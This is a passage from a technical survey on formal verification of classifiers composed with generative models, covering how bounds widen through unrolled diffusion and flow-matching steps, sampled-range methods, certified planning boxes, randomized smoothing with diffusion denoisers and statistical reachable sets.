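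Sampling the ranges makes soundness probabilistic. A sampled range can never be wider than the true one, and the lines that bound a ReLU are valid only inside the range used to draw them. For example, if a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1 but the samples reach only from −0.9 to 0.9, the upper line passes through (−0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0.9). At an input of 1, the line gives an upper bound of 0.95, but the ReLU outputs 1. If the ranges are correct, everything after this step is as sound as in CROWN.

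Marzari and colleagues give two guarantees. Under the weaker one, the final bound holds on at least a chosen fraction of the region, such as 99.9%, with a chosen confidence. This adds little to plain testing, because if 4,603 random points all satisfy the property, we can already be 99% confident that at least 99.9% of the region does.

The stronger guarantee covers the whole region and requires widening each sampled range by an amount estimated from the gaps between the most extreme samples. Each range is then correct with probability at least 1 − 2p, so the ranges for all m neurons are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. The estimate assumes that the extreme values follow a particular kind of distribution, and it holds only in the limit of many samples. It also requires a differentiable network, so ReLU networks need every ReLU split into its on and off cases first.

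The reported 99% confidence for whole networks is hard to reconcile with this formula. With p = 0.01 and 350,000 samples, the widening averaged 8.8% of the smallest observed value on a digit classifier with at least 1,024 neurons. For 99% confidence over all the neurons, p must be below 0.000005. The widening is roughly proportional to 1/p, so it would be about 2,000 times as large, which would make the ranges useless. The practical results therefore probably correspond to a much weaker guarantee for the whole network. However, on the one network where Marzari and colleagues compared the final bounds with exact ones, all ten output ranges were valid and tighter than those from α-CROWN.

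A long latent vector would make sampled ranges less reliable. For example, a neuron that adds up 100 latent variables, each between −1 and 1, has a true range of −100 to 100, but 350,000 random samples would typically reach only about ±26. The correction would have to estimate the rest of the range from a few extreme samples.

The most relevant test placed a small image-changing network in front of a classifier of colour photographs. The network's 16 inputs control smooth variations in brightness across the image, so the queries resemble those with a generator. With a limit of 300 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN alone proved 69 of the 72 queries, refuted one and left two undecided. Adding PT-LiRPA settled those two as well and cut the total time from 1,554 to 409 seconds. On 24 queries about a larger image classifier, it raised the number settled as robust from 15 to 21 and left none undecided.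 The extra answers from PT-LiRPA are not proofs in the usual sense. Under the competition's scoring rules, guessing on undecided queries improves a tool's score only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right.

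## Can a proof be carried through the steps of a diffusion model?

Verifiers have carried proofs through diffusion models with six denoising steps and about thirty output numbers. Image generators usually have far more steps and outputs, and each extra step adds another copy of the network to the proof.

A diffusion model learns from training data mixed with noise. At noise level t, the noisy version of an image x₀ is

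x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · noise,

where the noise is standard normal and a_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest level to almost 0 at the highest. The denoiser, e(x_t, t), estimates the noise in x_t. Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM) start from pure noise x_T and add no more on the way down. Their update is

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · e(x_t, t)) / √a_t + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · e(x_t, t).

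The first term rescales the model's current estimate of the clean image, and the second adds back the amount of noise for the next lower noise level.

If u_t stands for this update, the generator is g(z) = u₁(u₂(…u_T(z)…)), and the composed query asks for a proof that

f(u₁(u₂(…u_T(z)…))) ∈ Y for every z in Z.

The update only scales and adds, so the denoiser is the only nonlinear part. If the denoiser uses ReLUs, the unrolled network is piecewise affine, and a complete verifier could in principle settle any query about it. But the unrolled network contains T copies of the denoiser, one for each sampling step. *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* is one of many works to note that running the denoiser takes up most of the computation in sampling. A verifier has to bound every neuron in every copy, and it cannot reuse the bounds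 because each copy receives a different range of inputs. For a denoiser with 100,000 ReLUs run for 50 steps, it has to bound five million ReLUs. The latent vector is also as large as the data.

### How quickly the bounds widen

A one-pixel example shows how a single step can loosen the bounds. Suppose a_t = 0.36 and a_{t−1} = 0.64, so the update becomes x_{t−1} = 1.333x_t − 0.467e. If the pixel is 0 in every training image, x_t is all noise and the ideal denoiser outputs e = 1.25x_t. The update then simplifies to x_{t−1} = 0.75x_t, so an input between −1 and 1 ends up between −0.75 and 0.75. Interval arithmetic bounds x_t and e separately and adds the worst cases, which gives ±1.92, so the computed range almost doubles when it should shrink. Linear bounds express e in terms of x_t, so the two terms partly cancel and the result is exact. A real denoiser is not linear, so some of the cancellation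 is lost.

Any such loss compounds with each step. If, for illustration, each step widened the bounds 1.5 times, six steps would widen them about 11 times and 50 steps about 600 million times. The factor would be lower for a smaller latent region, for a denoiser whose output changes slowly with its input, or for a verifier that carries linear bounds across several steps before boxing the result, as in the unrolled control loops above.

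The measured growth per step varies widely. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) trained small networks to predict the next state of a system of tanks, then applied each network repeatedly to its own output. They carried a zonotope from step to step without enclosing it in a box. With three-layer networks, the zonotope was 1.3 times as large as the sampled set of states at first and 4.3 times as large after 33 steps. With eight-layer networks, its median size passed a million after 11 steps and reached about 10³⁷ after 30, roughly a 45-fold increase per step, while the true set shrank by a factor of more than 10,000. But 19 of the 60 eight-layer runs stayed below a size of 10, so depth alone does not determine the growth.

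Their remedy is to build the network as the difference of two increasing functions. An increasing function has its largest and smallest outputs at opposite corners of a box, so two ordinary passes through the network give valid bounds, and training can penalize their width directly. These bounds stayed close to the true set over the whole run. The design suits a generator less well, because Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the bounds are at least as wide as the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. A pixel that goes from dark to light and back along a latent line has a range of 1 but a total variation of 2, and a good generator makes many pixels do this.

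Repetition also affects worst-case complexity. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies whether some starting point in a box reaches a target region when a ReLU network with four neurons per layer is applied repeatedly. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can answer this question in every case. If there is a limit, written in ordinary digits, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, a class believed to be far harder than NP. A diffusion sampler runs a fixed number of steps, and once these are unrolled the problem is NP-complete, as it is for a GAN. The result therefore does not put diffusion models in a harder class, but it shows that making the denoiser narrow would not remove the worst case. With a small error tolerance, the NP-completeness result extends to sigmoid, tanh and GELU networks with six neurons per layer.

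### Attention, normalisation and smooth activations

Image denoisers are rarely plain ReLU networks. Many contain attention, which averages values using positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two weights, each between 0.3 and 0.7, and both values are 1. The average is always 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately and gives a range from 0.6 to 1.4. Bounding the products and softmax used to compute the weights loosens the range further.

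Normalisation layers divide by a standard deviation computed from their own input, so doubling every input doubles the standard deviation and leaves the output unchanged. If a verifier bounds the numerator and denominator separately, and each may double, its bounds allow the output to be anything from half to twice its true value. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the output bounds can become enormous. Akinwande and colleagues kept such divisions out of their generators for this reason.

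GenBaB can split all these operations, as well as smooth activations such as GELU. But in a diffusion model they recur at every step, so the number of places to split grows with T. Any layers of the denoiser that depend only on the noise level t don't make verification harder, because t is a fixed number in each copy and the verifier can compute those layers in advance.

### Six steps, verified

In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) verified GANs and diffusion models that plan paths. Each model takes a starting position and a latent vector and outputs a sequence of later positions. They verified the models against conditions written in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how a quantity changes over time, such as "always stay clear of the walls" or "eventually reach the goal".

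Such a formula can be computed like a small network. Each position has a margin, such as its distance from an obstacle minus the required clearance. "Always" takes the smallest margin along the path, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of two results. A positive final value means the path satisfies the formula. The search for good latent vectors uses this value. The verifier instead bounds a true-or-false version attached to the end of the generator.

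The formula could not be proved for all likely latent vectors, because it is false for many of them. The next table shows the share of generated paths that satisfied the formula, with and without guidance. Guidance here means adjusting the latent vector by gradient search to raise the margin.

| Task | GAN | GAN, guided | Diffusion | Diffusion, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 8% | 100% | 26% | 87% |
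| Left turn at a crossroads | 27% | 72% | 36% | 100% |
| Avoiding obstacles | 11% | 96% | 9% | 56% |
| Drone over a city | 47% | 99% | not run | not run |

Giacomarra and colleagues instead look for parts of the latent space where the formula provably holds:

1. Draw a random latent vector and improve it by gradient search.
2. Place a box around it that extends 0.01 in each direction, and use CROWN to check that every latent vector in the box gives a satisfying path.
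3. Widen the box by 0.005 in each direction and check again, until the proof fails or the box meets an earlier one.
4. Repeat from new starting points, for up to 20 boxes with a GAN and five with a diffusion model.

The restricted generator then draws latent vectors only from these boxes. It picks a box in proportion to its probability under the original Gaussian, then draws each coordinate from a normal distribution cut off at the sides of the box. Every path it produces satisfies the formula, and any two latent vectors inside the boxes keep their original relative likelihood. Once the boxes existed, the restricted diffusion model took about 2 seconds to produce 200 satisfying paths. Sampling from the original model and discarding failures took 15 seconds, and guidance took an hour.

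The boxes cover very little of the latent space. With 30 latent variables, a box that extends 0.1 on each side of zero has a Gaussian probability of about 10⁻³³. The restricted generator may therefore produce only slight variations on a few paths. Giacomarra and colleagues compare the likelihoods of its latent vectors with those of the original model, but 200 nearly identical paths could score as well as 200 varied ones. The guarantee also applies to only one starting position at a time.

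#### Why the diffusion models took longer

One verification pass took about 2 minutes for a GAN and 120 minutes for a diffusion model. Widening a box from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 19 passes, or about 38 hours for a diffusion model. Verification with a diffusion model was infeasible for the three-dimensional drone task, which needed a larger latent vector and more steps.

These times are for a considerably simplified setup. The diffusion models used six steps and the noiseless DDIM update. In two of the three tasks they planned shorter paths than the GANs, and their formulas were less strict. But the factor of 60 does not isolate how much denoising adds to verification time, because the comparison did not equalise the size of the networks or the latent vectors. A diffusion model needs two latent variables for each position in a two-dimensional plan, while the GANs' latent vectors matched the length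 of the path.

Much of the factor could come from depth alone. Fingerhut and colleagues note that the time for CROWN grows with the square of the number of layers, because it works backwards through all the earlier layers to bound each new one. Six copies of a network would take 36 times as long as one. By the same rule, a pass over 50 steps of this small planner would take almost six days, and a pass over 1,000 steps more than six years. Giacomarra and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but they do not report times for different numbers of steps. The time for a single CROWN pass does not grow that fast, but splitting can make the total time grow exponentially if the bounds are too loose.

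In this experiment, the generator feeds into a logical check made mostly of minimums and maximums, which is far easier to bound than an image classifier. The experiment shows that a verifier can get useful bounds through six denoising steps, but not whether those bounds would still be useful after passing through a classifier that takes thousands of pixels as input.

### Replacing many steps with one

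Running DDIM with a single step does not work well. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that one-step denoising approximates the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If the noisy image is pure noise, that average is roughly the average of the whole training set, which is a blur.

Distillation trains a new network to reproduce in one pass what the original does in many. A consistency model learns to map an image at any noise level directly to the clean image at the end of its path. With either method, the composed network has one copy of the generator, as with a GAN, so nothing compounds across steps. But the latent vector is usually still as large as the image, and the network may still contain attention and normalisation. If the one-step model reproduces the original faithfully, it must also bend the latent region into the same shape, so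 the convex barrier still limits relaxations. Ma and colleagues tried a single-step generator that needed only a short latent vector, but its images had only 128 pixels.

### Denoising in a compressed space

Latent diffusion models denoise a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end. Stable Diffusion, for example, denoises 16,384 numbers and decodes them into 786,432 pixel values. Compression reduces the computation needed to bound each copy of the denoiser, but the verifier must still bound all T copies and then the decoder.

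The designer can leave the denoising steps out of the proof by defining the region in the compressed space, after the last step. The verifier then needs to analyze only the decoder and the classifier, as with a VAE. The proof covers every image whose compressed vector lies in the region, whatever noise it came from. A box in that space may also contain vectors that the diffusion model would never produce, and these could make the proof fail. Sampling the diffusion model could give a statistical estimate, but not a proof, of how often its outputs land in the region.

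### Flow matching and differential equations

Flow matching replaces the noise levels with continuous time. As *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) sets out, a network v gives each point a velocity, and a sample moves from noise at time 0 to data at time 1 by following dx/dt = v(x, t). A computer has to take finite steps, the simplest being

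x_{k+1} = x_k + v(x_k, t_k)/N

for N equal steps. This again unrolls into N copies of one network.

The formula also shows why the number of steps is a poor guide to how loose the bounds will be. Suppose that v changes by at most L times as much as its input. Even with the best possible range for v at each step, boxing the result can widen the bounds by a factor of up to 1 + L/N. Over all N steps, that is at most (1 + L/N)ᴺ, which approaches eᴸ as N grows. This limit is about 7 for L = 2 and about 500 million for L = 20. More steps always take longer to verify, but a small L limits how much the bounds widen, however many steps there are. Training for straighter paths would also let the sampler take fewer steps.

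The last part of the path is likely the hardest to verify. The ideal velocity can grow without limit as time approaches 1, so samplers stop slightly early. *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) describes a related pattern in a 1,000-step diffusion model, where the gap between the generated and true distributions grew rapidly near the end. That gap measures the model's errors, not the looseness of a verifier's bounds, but both may have the same cause if the final steps amplify small differences.

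Neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs, are networks defined by such a velocity, and some verification methods apply to them directly. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) computes the set of states they can reach. *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) uses global optimisation to enclose the reachable states in a ball or ellipsoid, with a guarantee that holds at a chosen confidence level. The limit on the number of iterations this takes includes a factor equal to the ratio of two radii raised to the power 2n, where n is the number of dimensions. If the ratio is 2, that factor is 16 for two dimensions and about 10¹⁸ for thirty. The method may need fewer iterations than this worst-case limit, but the limit gives no assurance that it is practical for images with thousands of values.

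To answer the composed query, a proof about the continuous-time equation must also account for the deployed sampler's finite steps, which make its outputs differ slightly from the exact solution. Bournez and colleagues show that their hardness results also hold for neural ODEs in discrete steps, with as few as five dimensions. *TorchLean* (2026) defines diffusion samplers and their continuous-time versions in the proof assistant Lean, so such properties can be stated precisely. Its theorems cover general facts about samplers, such as how far errors can spread, but do not prove that a trained denoiser behaves well.

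### Leaving the diffusion model out

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) call direct verification of diffusion and flow-matching planners intractable. They say that verification tools scale to only a few hundred neurons. The GANs in the verification competition are far larger, but the figure of a few hundred is for controllers that a verifier must follow over many time steps.

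One method samples a plan from the generator and treats it as fixed. A separate controller with at most 100 neurons steers the vehicle along the plan, and the verifier bounds the vehicle's position at every step, for all starting states in a small box and all disturbances up to a given size. If the bounds stay in the safe region, the method adds the plan to a library of certified plans. The method worked for a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables. The generator can be any size because the verifier does not analyze it.

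This guarantees that the vehicle can follow certain plans safely, but it doesn't cover the plans that the generator might produce next. For images, the equivalent would be generating one picture and verifying the classifier in a small pixel ball around it. That is an ordinary robustness query, which no longer covers the set of realistic variations.

### Diffusion models as a defence against pixel noise

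A diffusion model can also help to certify a classifier without any bounds on its layers. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed version that labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has probability at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, the answer cannot change within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

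of the image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, R is about 1.16. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so a denoiser can clean each copy first. A diffusion model is well suited to this because it is trained to remove this kind of noise. The method picks the noise level at which (1 − a_t)/a_t = σ², scales the image to match, and denoises it in one step. DiffSmooth then makes several versions of each cleaned copy, each with a smaller amount of noise added, and averages the classifier's confidence over them before the final vote.

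On ImageNet, this raised the share of images correctly classified with a certified radius of 1.5 from 36% to 53%. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, shifts each colour value by about one grey level. The extra votes took little time compared with denoising. For 10,000 noisy copies of one image, denoising took 553 seconds and classification took 11.

Smoothing scales to large networks because it only runs them, without analyzing their internals. But the certificate covers only a ball of pixel changes, and turning a head changes the pixels by far more than the ball allows. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, including the noise and the vote, rather than to f itself. In smoothing, the diffusion model is part of the system under test, whereas in the composed query it defines the set of images. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain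 conditions, denoising probably returns an image close to the original, and *NADD* (2026) proves a similar bound for a later method. Neither bound establishes what label the classifier gives to every image in a latent region.

A designer could add the noise to the latent vector instead, as Peychev and colleagues did with a flow, and take a vote over f(g(z + noise)). The certificate would cover a ball of latent vectors and work for any number of denoising steps. But it would show only that the majority label stays the same throughout the ball. The classifier could still mislabel an individual image generated from a vector in the ball.

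### Statistical reachable sets

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to describe the states a physical system can reach. They train it on recorded trajectories, then score a new state by adding a little noise to it and measuring how badly the denoiser estimates that noise. States like those in the training data get low scores. The predicted reachable set contains every state that scores below a threshold, and they choose the threshold using separate calibration data.

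The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the set misses at most a share α of the states at every time step, where α = 0.1% and δ = 20%. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the diffusion model, because a poor model makes the set too large but not invalid. For a chaotic oscillator with two state variables, the set missed 0.08% of test states and fitted the true set more closely than one based on a normalizing flow.

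The largest test simulates two reacting chemicals on a 64 × 64 grid, which gives 8,192 state variables. The measured miss rate was 0.008%, but the formal guarantee does not seem to follow from the stated sample size of 2,000 calibration trajectories. If the true miss rate were 0.1%, there would be a 13.5% chance of seeing no misses among 2,000 states. The method requires this chance to be below 0.4% at each of the 50 time steps, which would take at least 5,500 trajectories.

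Even a valid guarantee of this kind does not answer the composed query, because the set may miss some states without identifying them, and the guarantee does not cover a classifier or controller. One could try to add one by asking a verifier to prove f(x) ∈ Y for every x with a score below the threshold. With the added noise held fixed, computing the score takes only a few separate passes through the denoiser, so nothing compounds from step to step. However, the verifier would have to search a set with no simple shape across all 8,192 dimensions.
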